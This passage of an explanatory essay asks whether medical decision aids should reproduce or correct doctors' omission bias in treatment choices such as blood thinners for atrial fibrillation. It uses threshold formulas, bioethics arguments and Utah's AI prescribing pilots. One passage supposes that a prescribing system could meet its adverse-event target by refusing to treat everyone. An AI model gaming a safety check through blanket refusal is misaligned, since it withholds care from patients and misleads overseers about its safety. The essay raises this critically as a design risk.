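# Should medical AI keep or correct doctors' omission bias and relational judgments of risk?

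## What omission bias, anticipated regret and relational risk judgments are

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. *MRI Screening for Chronic Anticoagulation in Atrial Fibrillation* reports that about 32 percent of patients who have these strokes die within a year, compared with about 14 percent for other strokes. Warfarin, for decades the standard blood thinner for this condition, prevents roughly two thirds of the strokes but also causes bleeding, which is sometimes fatal. A doctor who withholds warfarin may see a stroke it would have prevented, and a doctor who prescribes it may see a bleed it caused.

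Many doctors weigh these two harms differently. In a 2021 review, *Patients' and clinicians' perceptions of oral anticoagulants in atrial fibrillation*, the most common theme was physicians' worry about causing a bleed, and in one Spanish study patients would accept more bleeds to avoid a stroke than physicians would. Doctors' choices may also depend on how bad they expect to feel afterwards and on their relationship with the patient. Software now advises on medical choices and in a few places makes them. Its designers have to decide, or leave to chance, whether it will keep these habits, remove them, or weigh the harms as the patient would.

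### The terms, and what they leave out

Omission bias means preferring inaction, or judging harm from inaction less harshly, when acting would lead to an equal or better outcome. A doctor shows it if he withholds a blood thinner from a 78-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation who would, on the best estimates, be better off taking it, because he would have caused a bleed but not a stroke. Psychologists have studied omission bias mostly through imagined choices, such as whether to vaccinate, but clinicians sometimes recognize it in themselves. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a 2025 review, describes a case report on a 15-year-old boy whose doctors later reflected that they had judged the risk of bleeding from a blood thinner worse than the risk of a clot growing and reaching his lungs.

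Action bias, the opposite of omission bias, is a preference for intervening when waiting would be as good or better. In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (2004), Baron and Ritov considered reports that people sometimes show action bias, and the suggestion that some apparent omission bias is actually a preference for whatever is normal in the situation.

Status quo bias is a preference for whatever is already in place, whether or not keeping it requires an act. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, found it in experiments and in university staff's choices of health plans and retirement programs. They counted both doing nothing and sticking to an earlier decision as the status quo. The two usually coincide, but they differ when things will change unless somebody acts. Suppose the 78-year-old woman already takes warfarin and her prescription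 runs out next week. A doctor with status quo bias would renew it, while one with only omission bias would let it lapse.

In *Status-quo and omission biases* (1992), Ritov and Baron used scenarios in which either action or inaction could preserve the status quo. Their subjects reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that came from action, whether or not the action had preserved the status quo, and preferred inaction even when it brought change. At least part of what looks like status quo bias is therefore omission bias. Testers can use the same method on doctors or software by presenting paired frames, which are two versions of one case with the same possible outcomes but the default course of events reversed.

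Ordinary caution is different. If the woman has had two stomach bleeds, the drug may well do her more harm than good, and a doctor is right to withhold it. *Impact of stated barriers on proposed warfarin prescription for atrial fibrillation*, a survey of Canadian physicians, found that respondents gave the risk of bleeding, the risk of falls and doubts about whether the patient would take the drug properly as reasons to prescribe it less. Any of these can be a sound reason, or an acceptable excuse for a doctor who is uneasy about prescribing the drug.

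Doctors may also have the facts wrong. Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues (2014), in *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, interviewed 242 physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. The physicians' median estimate of the chance that tuberculosis drugs would kill a patient was 0.7 percent, while the published figure was 0.09 percent. A doctor who believes the higher figure and acts on it needs the correct one, and may have no bias toward inaction.

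An error of omission is a failure to recommend or do something needed, whatever the cause. According to *Vitamin K antagonists*, a review of warfarin and related drugs, registries published between 2005 and 2009 suggest that 30 to 60 percent of eligible patients with atrial fibrillation received no blood thinner. Omission bias may explain some of these cases, but so may missed follow-ups, patients' refusals or the cost of monitoring. Doctors also made the opposite error. In a later international registry, 43 percent of patients in the lowest category of stroke risk received a blood thinner, which a dislike of acting would hardly produce.

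Anticipated regret is the regret a person expects to feel if a choice turns out badly, and it influences that choice. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, distinguish regret of omission, over failing to give a beneficial treatment, from regret of commission, over giving an unnecessary treatment that did harm. The doctor may picture the woman's daughter at the bedside after a bleed or after a stroke, and the more painful picture will influence the decision more. Anticipated regret is one possible cause of omission bias, but in another doctor, or in the same doctor after a bad month, it may cause the opposite bias, toward treating.

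A relational factor is a feature of the relationship between clinician, patient and family, such as trust, long acquaintance or fear of blame, that changes a decision. A relational risk judgment is an estimate of risk, or a willingness to accept it, that changes with such a factor. Suppose a doctor has known a patient for twenty years. He may estimate her chance of a bleed as higher than he would for a stranger with the same chart, or he may give the same estimate but be less willing to accept the risk. Researchers can check his estimate against what happens to similar patients, but they have no such check for his willingness. If he knows from long acquaintance that she falls more often than she admits, his higher estimate is the better one.

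### The treatment threshold and the harm weight

In the 1970s, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave the standard answer to how sure a doctor must be that a patient has a disease before treating it. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they extended it to the choice of whether to test first. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the derivation, which needs three quantities. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has it, meaning how much better she does with treatment than without, and H the net harm, in the same units, of treating a patient who does not have it.

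Treatment then brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × H. The doctor should treat when the gain is larger:

pB > (1 − p)H

The two sides are equal at the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating:

p* = H / (H + B)

With B = 8 and H = 2, the threshold is 2/10, or 0.20. The more a treatment helps relative to the harm it does, the less certain the doctor needs to be.

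Now let the doctor count harm from treatment more heavily than equal harm from disease, by a factor w. This factor is the harm weight, and a weight of 1 means that both harms count the same. Replacing H with wH gives

p* = wH / (wH + B)

If B and H stay the same, a weight of 2 raises the threshold to 4/12, or 0.33, and a weight of 4 raises it to 0.50.

With a harm weight of 2, patients whose probability of disease is between 20 and 33 percent lose their treatment. Below 20 percent nobody treats at either weight, and above 33 percent everybody does. If 100 patients with a 30 percent probability go untreated, the 30 who have the disease each forgo a benefit of 8 units, or 240 in total, and the 70 who don't each avoid a harm of 2, or 140 in total. The net loss is 100 units, or one per patient. The loss per patient shrinks to nothing near 20 percent and grows to about 1.3 units near 33 percent.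 The damage from a harm weight therefore depends a good deal on how many patients are in that range. If nearly all candidates for a treatment were clear cases, a weight of 2 would make hardly any difference.

H covers only the harm treatment does to patients without the disease, and B already accounts for the harm to patients who have it. A doctor who overweights every harm from treatment will therefore also see a smaller B, so his threshold will be higher than the formula predicts with w alone.

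Not everyone accepts a weight of 1 as the rational benchmark. In *Rational decision making in medicine*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017) discuss tuberculosis, where the benefit of treatment is about 36 times the harm by one estimate. The threshold for treatment is then a 1/37, or 2.7 percent, chance of disease, and a doctor who follows it will treat many people who do not have tuberculosis. They think this can hardly be rational, so they consider versions of the threshold that include regret.

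The South Asian interviews come close to measuring physicians' harm weight. Sreeramareddy and colleagues asked physicians to score two mistakes on a ten-point scale. The median score was 9 for leaving a tuberculosis patient untreated and 3 for treating someone who did not have the disease. That ratio of 3 implies a threshold of 25 percent, while published data on deaths and illness gave a ratio of 16 and a threshold of 5.9 percent. Raising the threshold from 5.9 to 25 percent takes a harm weight of a little over 5. This looks like a strong lean toward inaction, although these doctors plainly thought that leaving the disease untreated was the worse mistake. Some of the gap may come from the scale, because scores from 1 to 10 cannot express a ratio of 16.

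### The same threshold for a preventive drug

Blood thinners require a variant of the formula because the 78-year-old woman is known to have atrial fibrillation, and the uncertainty is whether she will have a stroke. For such cases, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues apply the threshold to the risk of the event without treatment. The threshold equals the harm weight times the added risk of harm from the drug, divided by the fraction of events the drug prevents.

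Their example is a related one, patients who have already had a clot in a leg or lung and must decide whether to stay on a blood thinner. In the trial they use, 7.1 percent of patients on placebo had another clot, against 1.3 percent on the drug rivaroxaban, a reduction of 81 percent. The drug raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. At a weight of 1, the treatment threshold is 0.048/0.812, or 5.9 percent. The average patient in the placebo group was above that, so she should take the drug. At a weight of 2, the threshold is 11.8 percent, so she should not. Any weight above about 1.2 reverses the advice for her, so a very mild aversion to causing harm can change a close decision.

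Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues cite evidence that most patients, by contrast, consider a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4 percent. Some patients would accept no extra bleeds to prevent a clot, while others would accept 22, which lowers the threshold to 0.3 percent.

The figure of three quarters reflects how bad the two events are for the people who suffer them, not an action bias. The weight of 2 in the earlier example counted harm twice as heavily because the treatment had caused it. Both enter the formula in the same place, so nobody can tell from a doctor's threshold alone which of them moved it. Much of the disagreement over whether to correct doctors depends on this distinction. *Values and preferences in oral anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation*, a study protocol from 2008, points out that if patients who understand their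 options share their doctors' aversion to bleeding, then the low rates of treatment are appropriate.

### Kinds of decision aid

A decision aid is software that estimates risk, recommends a medical choice or helps someone make one. The oldest kind is the risk score. CHADS2, for example, estimates the yearly risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation by adding points for heart failure, high blood pressure, age, diabetes and an earlier stroke. Such a score contains no harm weight until a guideline panel picks the total at which doctors should treat. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues complain that panels routinely publish these cut-offs without showing how they calculated them or what values they assumed.

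Other systems learn from treatment records. In imitation learning, developers train a system to predict and repeat what people did in recorded cases. If the doctors in the records treated only above 33 percent, the system will tend to recommend treatment only above that threshold, even though nobody entered a weight of 2.

Both clinicians and patients now get advice from language models, the systems behind chatbots. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In fine-tuning, they adjust it on a smaller set of examples or ratings so that it answers the way they want. One common form of fine-tuning, learning from feedback, trains the model towards answers that human raters prefer. A harm weight could come from the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples or the raters' preferences, and the developers may not know it is there.

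A few systems prescribe without a visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in Becker's Hospital Review on October 5 that software from Nolla Health would write first prescriptions for acne under physicians' oversight. An adult in Utah answers a questionnaire, scans her face from five angles and gets a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes, with a prescription if appropriate, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). The software can choose only among preapproved treatments. It offers no oral drugs and does not cover severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

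Utah had already let another company's software renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions and changes to treatment, so the renewal software only continues an earlier decision, while the acne software makes the first decision itself.

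Physicians approve every acne prescription for the first 100 patients, review cases afterwards for up to 500 more, and then check a sample. Accounts differ on how many physicians check each early prescription and how often they do the later reviews. The state relaxes its rules for twelve months under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), but expressly gives no endorsement.

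To advance to each new stage, the company must meet safety targets that include 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. Agreement is a sensible check, and the company reports that clinicians already accept more than 96 percent of the software's recommendations. But the agreement target also rewards software that weighs harms as the reviewing physicians do, however they weigh them. This matters little for mild acne but would matter more for a blood thinner. If the count of adverse events left out strokes among patients the system refused to treat, it could meet that target by refusing everyone, and only the physicians' own willingness to treat would keep it from meeting the agreement target too.

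### Three answers

People who think about what a decision aid should do with these tendencies give three main answers.

- **Correct them.** The aid should count harm from treatment and equal harm from disease the same, and recommend whatever leaves the patient better off, however the doctor would feel about it and whoever the patient is to him.
- **Keep them.** Doctors' restraint and their attention to relationships carry knowledge and moral sense that the formula lacks, so the aid should reproduce them.
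- **Let the patient's values decide.** The aid should find out how the patient herself weighs a bleed against a stroke, and harm from acting against harm from waiting, and put her weight in place of the doctor's.

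## The case for correcting clinicians' preference for inaction

The argument for correcting doctors comes mainly from Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his frequent co-author Ilana Ritov. Applied to medicine, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Patients care about what happens to them, and not about whether an act or an omission caused it.
2. Medicine exists for patients.
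3. Equal harms to a patient should therefore count equally, however they come about.

The second premise is hardly controversial. *The Application Matters* (2026), a blog post on statistics and medical ethics, quotes an oath that students at Weill Cornell Medical College began taking in 2005, in which they vow that "above all else I will serve the highest interests of my patients". Most of the dispute is about the first premise.

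### The view from the patient's side

Baron (1994), in *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, describes a girl who has a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from a disease. A vaccine will prevent the disease but has a 5 in 10,000 chance of killing her. Since she wants to live, she should want whoever decides for her to vaccinate. If that person refuses because he doesn't want to endanger anyone by his own act, he doubles her risk of death. Baron grants that she might accept this out of concern for his feelings. But she has no reason to want people in general to follow his rule, and neither does anyone else who might be in her place.

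Many people feel that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and philosophers often treat such feelings as evidence. Baron (1996), in *Do no harm*, does not, because the feeling is what is in dispute. Without it, he thinks the main reason left for advising people either way is concern for what those affected want. He considers an official deciding whether to approve a drug whose side effects are as bad as the disease but less likely. If he were that official and blocked the drug because of a rule against causing harm, despite believing people would be healthier with it, he says he would be "imposing my moral intuitions on people to their overall detriment".

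In 1990 Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine that their child had the same 10 in 10,000 chance of dying, this time from flu, and to name the highest death rate they would accept from a vaccine. Most answered well below 9, and these reluctant subjects averaged about 5, a harm weight of 2. Subjects were also reluctant when they imagined setting policy for many children. Some said they would be more responsible for deaths from the vaccine than for deaths from failing to vaccinate. Baron reports that in a later experiment the bias largely disappeared when subjects had to consider what the people affected would want. That is some evidence for the first premise, although people may have given the answer that the question invited.

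Baron doesn't claim that the premise holds for everyone. He grants that if most people in some condition would want doctors to withhold life support but not to kill them, a doctor who doesn't know a particular patient's wishes should respect that difference. But he doubts that many people have such wishes once they put their moral opinions aside. His case therefore depends on a factual claim about patients, and a patient who really does mind harm from treatment more than equal harm from disease is an exception.

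Doctors have a further reason to give full weight to harms they fail to prevent, and it doesn't depend on the rest of Baron's philosophy. Ordinary morality excuses strangers for many such harms, but a doctor takes on a duty to act when he agrees to be a patient's doctor. In Baron's example, a patient's blood test has an alarming result. If some other doctor happens to see it lying on a table, she doesn't expect to hear from him, but her own doctor must tell her, and she can sue him if he doesn't. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, subjects likewise thought it worse to say nothing about a car's possible fault when the buyer was a friend than when the buyer was a stranger, though they judged an outright lie almost equally bad in both cases. On this view, a doctor who has known a patient for twenty years has less excuse than usual for letting harm happen.

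### Why doctors might weigh the harms unequally

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, suggest that sensible people weigh harm from action more heavily than harm from inaction because they stretch a useful rule too far. It makes sense to blame someone more for causing harm than for failing to prevent it, because people who cause harm have usually intended it and made some effort, while those who fail to prevent it often didn't know about it. But a doctor deciding about a blood thinner has thought about both outcomes and wants the patient to do well whichever he chooses, so the usual reason for the distinction doesn't apply. Spranca and colleagues compare the mistake to that of a student who learns to find the area of a parallelogram by multiplying base by height, then wrongly uses the same formula for a trapezoid. They also offer the less flattering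 explanation that the rule is convenient because it lets people ignore harm they don't actively cause.

*How are treatment decisions for myocardial infarction made*, a British interview study about heart attacks in patients with advanced kidney disease, fits the less flattering explanation fairly well. Treatment may leave these patients needing dialysis. Several clinicians worried more about causing harm by treating than by doing nothing, and many described harm from treatment as their fault. They tended to dwell on the risks of treating when they discussed their own decisions, but more often complained of delays and omissions when they discussed other people's. Waiting is equally dangerous for the patient in both cases, but a different person would be to blame. Still, interviews cannot establish whether these patients received too little treatment.

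*The Application Matters* has an example that shows how odd the weighting can look to the person at risk. You are about to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver that holds one bullet, and someone offers you a seven-chamber revolver that also holds one. Switching lowers your chance of death from 1 in 6 to 1 in 7. If the two games are independent, there is a 6 in 42 chance that switching saves you and a 5 in 42 chance that it kills you when you would otherwise have lived. If a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a life saved by it, the sum is 6 − (2 × 5), or −4, so by this weighting you should keep the more dangerous gun. Any harm weight above 1.2 leads to the same conclusion.

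The post quotes Koch and colleagues, who reply that a physician might reasonably prefer standard care in a comparable medical case, because the weights express the decision-maker's own preferences. Baron disputes this reasoning. He thinks the patient's preferences should set the weights, since she is the one who may die from the physician's decision. The post leaves the trade-off to the patient and her physician, and does not recommend that statisticians optimize treatment.

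### The cost to 1,000 patients

No doctor follows "first, do no harm" literally. Louis Lasagna, an American physician who worked on rethinking the Hippocratic Oath, pointed out that doing so would deny everyone important treatment, since only inert remedies are sure to do no harm. A harm weight of 2 is a much milder form of the same caution.

In the earlier example, with B = 8 and H = 2, a harm weight of 2 raised the treatment threshold from 0.20 to 0.33. Take 1,000 patients whose probabilities of disease are spread evenly between the two thresholds. Their average probability is 26.7 percent, so about 267 have the disease and 733 don't. If doctors leave all of them untreated:

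- The 267 patients with the disease each forgo 8 units of benefit, about 2,133 in total.
- The 733 patients without it each avoid 2 units of harm, about 1,467 in total.
- The group as a whole is about 667 units worse off.

If a unit were a month of healthy life, the 1,000 patients would lose about 56 years between them.

Nearly three quarters of these patients are better off untreated. A doctor who withholds treatment from all of them will be right about most of the individuals he sees, so his own experience may well reinforce a policy that harms his patients more than it helps them. This is a good reason to want a calculation at the bedside, and it suggests that expertise may not protect against the bias. Psychologists had mostly studied lay people, but Scott Aberegg, an intensive care physician, tested specialists. In *Omission Bias Influences the Medical Decisions of Pulmonary Specialists*,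 Aberegg and Terry (2004) gave lung doctors cases in two versions that differed in the status quo, and concluded that omission bias influenced the doctors' decisions.

### What software adds

A cautious doctor affects only their own patients, and the next doctor may be bolder. *Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* distinguishes bias, which is error in a consistent direction, from noise, which is scatter between judgments. Suppose half of doctors have a harm weight of 1 and half have a weight of 2. About half of the 1,000 patients then get treated, and the expected loss is about 333 units. If every doctor follows an aid with a weight of 2, the noise disappears but the expected loss doubles to 667. A second opinion won't help if the second doctor consults the same aid. If the aid's weight is 1, the loss is zero. Getting the weight right therefore matters more when an aid is widely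 used.

In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues describe sessions with intensive care doctors at two hospitals to find out which criteria influence the choice to continue or withdraw life-sustaining treatment. They aimed to make these choices more consistent. European intensive care units differ considerably in such decisions, so patients could well benefit from consistency. But if the doctors at both hospitals share a bias, an aid that reproduces their judgments will standardize that bias too.

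Software also lacks one of the few good reasons for giving harm from treatment extra weight. Baron counts the regret of the person who acts among the consequences, so a human doctor has some reason to weigh that harm a little more heavily. A decision aid feels no regret, though the doctor who signs the prescription may still blame himself for a bleed. His hospital should help him with that, but hiding the better option from the next patient is a poor way to do it.

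Correction may also be easier in software than in doctors. Baron thinks it is useless to call something a bias if nobody can correct it. Changing the habits of thousands of doctors would take years, while the designer of a risk score with a stated cut-off can change one number. A language model contains no such number, so correcting the model would take further training or careful instructions, and the result would be less certain.

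Software feels no guilt, but that doesn't make it neutral, because the company behind it can be sued. In Baron's example, the Sabin polio vaccine had a smaller total risk than the Salk vaccine, but people sued the makers of the Sabin vaccine many times for causing polio, while nobody sued the makers of the Salk vaccine for failing to prevent it. A company that sells advice on blood thinners may expect more lawsuits over bleeds than over strokes, and would then have a commercial reason to prefer a harm weight well above 1.

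### If the evidence is weaker than it looks

One objection is that the formula treats B and H as known, when doctors have good reason to distrust the published figures. Brown, de Barra and Earp (2022), in *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness*, argue that the effectiveness of many treatments is significantly uncertain because of flawed research methods, publication bias and conflicts of interest. *Underperforming the Market* (2014), a post on a blog about medical evidence, says that researchers often cannot replicate positive trials. If the true benefit in the example were 4 instead of 8, the treatment threshold at a weight of 1 would be 2/6, or 0.33, which is the threshold a doctor with a weight of 2 already uses. His apparent bias would then give the right answer, and an aid that corrected it would make his patients worse off.

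Defenders of correction can reply that uncertainty alone doesn't move the threshold. If B is equally likely to be 4 or 12, its average is still 8, and the expected gain from treating is unchanged. If published benefits are too high on average, the remedy is to lower B for the treatments with weak evidence. A harm weight applied to every treatment also penalizes drugs that large trials have tested well.

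Asking doctors both whether to start a drug and whether to stop it is one way to distinguish distrust of the evidence from a dislike of acting. A doctor who doubts that the drug works should be slow to start it and quick to stop it. If he is slow to do both, his doubts can't fully explain his reluctance.

The reply is good for treatments whose evidence someone has carefully discounted. For other treatments, an aid that takes the published benefit at face value may do worse than a skeptical doctor, even one who is skeptical for the wrong reason.

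### If the correction goes too far

Doctors also overtreat. Baron and Ritov reviewed reports of action bias in people generally, but *Ethics of Antibiotic Course Duration* suggests that physicians may underestimate the harms of overprescribing antibiotics, perhaps because a badly treated infection is more vivid to them than a side effect or antibiotic resistance. Inaction can also have causes other than omission bias. *When Doing Nothing Feels Safer*, a 2026 review of psychiatrists' failure to change treatments that aren't working, lists omission bias alongside patients' circumstances and the way clinics are organized, and warns that direct evidence is limited.

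A designer who attributed clinicians' entire preference for inaction to omission bias could harm patients. Suppose he assumes that every doctor gives the harm from treatment twice the weight it should have, and has the aid halve that weight to compensate. For a doctor who had no bias, the treatment threshold would fall from 0.20 to 1/9, or about 0.11. Treating 1,000 patients spread evenly between those two probabilities would leave them about 444 units worse off. This is the same kind of loss as the 667 units lost to excessive caution in the earlier example, though smaller.

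A correcting aid should aim at a weight of 1, whichever way the doctor leans, rather than at more treatment. Such an aid would sometimes recommend fewer antibiotics. It would also recommend restraint for patients who aren't very sick, as the critical care blog EMCrit advises. This needs no special rule, because the threshold rises to 0.67 if the possible benefit is only 1 and the harm is still 2.

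In intensive care, correcting omission bias may mean less treatment, because a doctor who prefers inaction will leave a ventilator running rather than switch it off. *Decision-Making Approaches Used to Limit Potentially Nonbeneficial Life-Prolonging Interventions*, a study based on interviews with clinicians, refers to a default tendency toward prolonging life in US hospitals. Currents' *Errors of Omission or Commission* (2025) describes patients with severe brain injuries whom surgeons have judged beyond help, and who then undergo more tests, escalating drugs and sometimes resuscitation, with no change in prognosis. Families' wishes and fear of lawsuits may account for much of this, and improving how an AI weighs harm would do little about either.

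Correction also doesn't require treating people who refuse. Baron thinks overriding patients weakens their authority over their own lives. He considers this usually a good reason to leave the decision with them, but one that can be outweighed. A decision aid can recommend the blood thinner at a weight of 1, and the patient can still turn it down.

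## The case for keeping clinicians' restraint

A doctor who is slow to treat may have better reasons than fear of blame. He may think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, or that published evidence makes treatments look better than they are. He may feel that he owes this patient something a calculation leaves out, or that a good doctor ought to feel worse about a bleed he caused than about a stroke he failed to prevent. People often treat these reasons as one, but they justify quite different amounts of restraint, and some of them make sense only for a human.

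### Doing harm and allowing it

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), the philosopher Philippa Foot compares two hospital cases. In the first, one patient needs a massive dose of a scarce drug to survive, and five others each need only a fifth of that dose. Most people would give the drug to the five. In the second, doctors could save several patients by killing one man and making a serum from his body. Most people are appalled by this, although the numbers are much the same. Foot argues that the duty not to injure people is generally stronger than the duty to help them. Making the serum would mean injuring one person to help others, whereas the doctors with the scarce drug are only choosing whom to help.

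*Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Warren Quinn's argument that the duty not to injure should be stronger than the duty to help. If other people could injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you lost, you would have no real say over your body, and it would in effect belong to the community. Frances Kamm adds that a person you let die loses only the life he would have had with your help, whereas a person you kill loses a life he had without your help.

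The best-known challenge comes from Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*. In his example, Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones goes into the bathroom meaning to drown his own cousin for the same reason, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Rachels thinks Jones behaved no better than Smith, and concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. He thinks killings usually seem worse because killers usually have worse motives. He adds that a doctor who deliberately let a patient die of a routinely curable illness could not defend himself by saying he had done nothing.

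Kamm doubts that the two men are equal. She thinks that if killing one of them would bring the boy back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Quinn's reply is more useful for medicine. He thinks the distinction concerns how much justification an act needs, not how bad an unjustified act is. The police may enter your home on grounds that would not excuse a neighbor, yet a police break-in without grounds is, if anything, worse than a neighbor's. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so comparing them can't settle whether doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it.

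Psychologists have raised a different doubt, that intuitions about such cases may depend on wording. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When the first plan was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble, but only 22 percent did when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying. Perhaps doing harm seems worse than failing to help only because people see the first as a loss and the second as a missed gain. Kamm answers with the case of a driver rushing five healthy people to get a snakebite remedy before a plague of snakes arrives. The driver may not run over someone blocking the road, even though the five also stand to lose their lives rather than miss a gain.

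The distinction therefore survives these challenges fairly well, but it gives much less support to a doctor who is withholding warfarin. Foot's examples set one person's life against other people's, but the 78-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation bears both the risk of a bleed and the risk of a stroke. Quinn's right against harm exists to give a person a say over her own body, so if she understands the drug and wants it, prescribing it respects that right.

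DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints*, give the example of Suraj, an unconscious man who will lose his leg unless a surgeon removes an infected toe. By their definition, you harm someone only if you leave him worse off than he would have been without your intervention, so the amputation doesn't harm Suraj. A blood thinner is a harder case because some patients who take it will bleed and would never have had a stroke. The drug does harm those patients by this definition, but nobody can identify them beforehand. When the woman decides, she can only compare her prospects with and without the drug.

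A permission to let harm happen also protects the person who would otherwise have to prevent it. In an example from Woollard in *The New Trolley Problem*, a snake has bitten Bob and he must reach a hospital quickly. He may not clear the road by pushing a boulder onto Victor, who is trapped on the slope below. But if the boulder is already rolling toward Victor, Bob need not stop and block it with his car, because Bob would die from the delay. A doctor who withholds warfarin has nothing comparable at stake, and he accepted a duty to look after the patient when he took her on.

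Foot's and Quinn's arguments support restraint more strongly when the harm may fall on someone other than the patient. Prescribing an antibiotic just in case may help resistant bacteria spread to people who gain nothing from the prescription and never agreed to the risk. A doctor has a respectable argument for giving that harm more weight than its probability and severity alone would.

### Nonmaleficence

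Nonmaleficence, the principle of not harming patients, resembles Foot's duty not to injure. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made it one of the four principles in their standard textbook of medical ethics, along with beneficence, respect for autonomy and justice. The Ethics Centre explains that, in their view, "first do no harm" means avoiding unnecessary or unjustifiable harm. A doctor should ask whether the harm is proportionate to the expected good, and whether another procedure would do as much good with less harm. A harm weight of 1 is enough for a doctor to choose the safer of two equally effective drugs.

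*Medical ethics*, a BMJ article on the four principles, recommends that health workers consider beneficence and nonmaleficence together and aim for net benefit. The principles are kept separate because we must not harm even the people we have no obligation to help. A patient's own doctor has both obligations to her, so on this reading nonmaleficence gives him no reason to put extra weight on a bleed.

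It doesn't excuse omissions either. DeGrazia and Millum hold people responsible both for the harms they cause and for those they have a duty to prevent. In one of their cases, a careless pharmacist gives a sick child only part of the dose her doctor prescribed. She improves, but less than she would have on the full dose, and they count the difference as harm.

### Whether a machine may hold back

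Woollard asks which parts of the distinction between doing and allowing harm still apply when a machine acts. In one example, a driverless car taking a passenger to the hospital comes upon a pedestrian trapped in a narrow road. If the car stops, the passenger will die. Woollard thinks it must still stop, because people need protection from being run over whether or not a human is driving.

Woollard reaches a different conclusion about whether a machine may stand by and allow harm. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd, and a car could save the crowd by hitting and killing him. Even if this were morally permissible, it would be too much to demand of a human driver. An empty driverless car has no life or body to protect, so Woollard doubts that it would be too much to require of the car, provided the law protected its makers and owners. She also thinks society has yet to settle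 when a person counts as doing harm through a machine. Some philosophers she discusses deny that such machines are agents and think it would be best if they simply produced the best outcomes, though even these philosophers hesitate over building a machine that violates people's rights.

For medical software, this would mean firm limits on treating people without their consent or harming one patient to benefit another. It would not justify withholding a drug that the patient would want.

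### When the evidence flatters treatment

Restraint can also be a rule of thumb for dealing with bad evidence. A harm weight of 2 corrects for a published benefit that is twice the true one, as in the earlier example, but it also corrects for much smaller errors if trials both overstate the benefit and understate the harm. Trials are often too short to detect late harms and tend to leave out the frailest patients. Suppose the published figures are B = 8 and H = 2, while the true ones are 6 and 3. The right threshold is then 3/9, or 0.33, and a doctor who applies a weight of 2 to the published figures would set the same threshold.

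If B′ and H′ are the true values, the weight that corrects the published ones is

w = (H′/H) × (B/B′)

In the example, this is 1.5 × 1.33, or 2. Because the errors multiply, a doctor can reach a weight well above 1 without being very cynical about medical research.

Correcting the figures for each drug is the better remedy. Until someone does that, a weight above 1 is a reasonable stopgap for poorly tested treatments, for both software and doctors.

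A second reason for caution is that some acts are hard to undo. Suppose a patient has a 30 percent chance of disease, and again B = 8 and H = 2. Treating her now brings an expected gain of 2.4 − 1.4, or 1 unit. Suppose also that the doctor will know in a week whether she has the disease, and that the delay reduces the benefit to a sick patient from 8 to 7. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 7, or 2.1 units, so the doctor should wait. If the delay instead reduces the benefit to 3, waiting is worth only 0.9, and the doctor should treat now. Waiting can therefore be the right choice even at a harm weight of 1, and any competent decision aid should be able to recommend it.

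Irreversibility doesn't always favor inaction, though. The woman can stop taking a blood thinner next week, but she can't undo a stroke. A bleed into the brain may be just as permanent, so irreversibility isn't a general reason for her doctor to wait. It is a much stronger reason to hold off on surgery or radiation.

Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, describe a disaster of this kind. Doctors looking for the cause of sudden infant deaths decided that an enlarged thymus, a gland in the chest, was blocking babies' airways. Their idea of a normal thymus came from dissected infants, most of them from poor families, whose glands had shrunk from disease and malnutrition, so healthy babies' glands looked enlarged. Doctors irradiated thousands of patients to shrink the gland, which greatly raised their risk of thyroid and breast cancer.

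Doubling the weight these doctors gave to harm would not have changed their decision. They thought they were preventing deaths, and they believed the harm was close to zero because they didn't know about the cancers. They needed better evidence that the gland was dangerous before doing something irreversible to a healthy child. The case is also selective, since doctors have been disastrously slow to adopt good practices too, including washing their hands.

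### What a doctor owes to a particular patient

Care ethics, which Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings developed in the 1980s, starts from relationships between people who depend on each other. It treats attention to a particular person's needs, rather than impartial rules, as basic to morality. A doctor who takes this view when deciding whether to prescribe a woman a blood thinner would ask what a bleed or a stroke would mean in her life. She may live alone, with nobody to find her after a fall, or she may fear a nursing home more than death.

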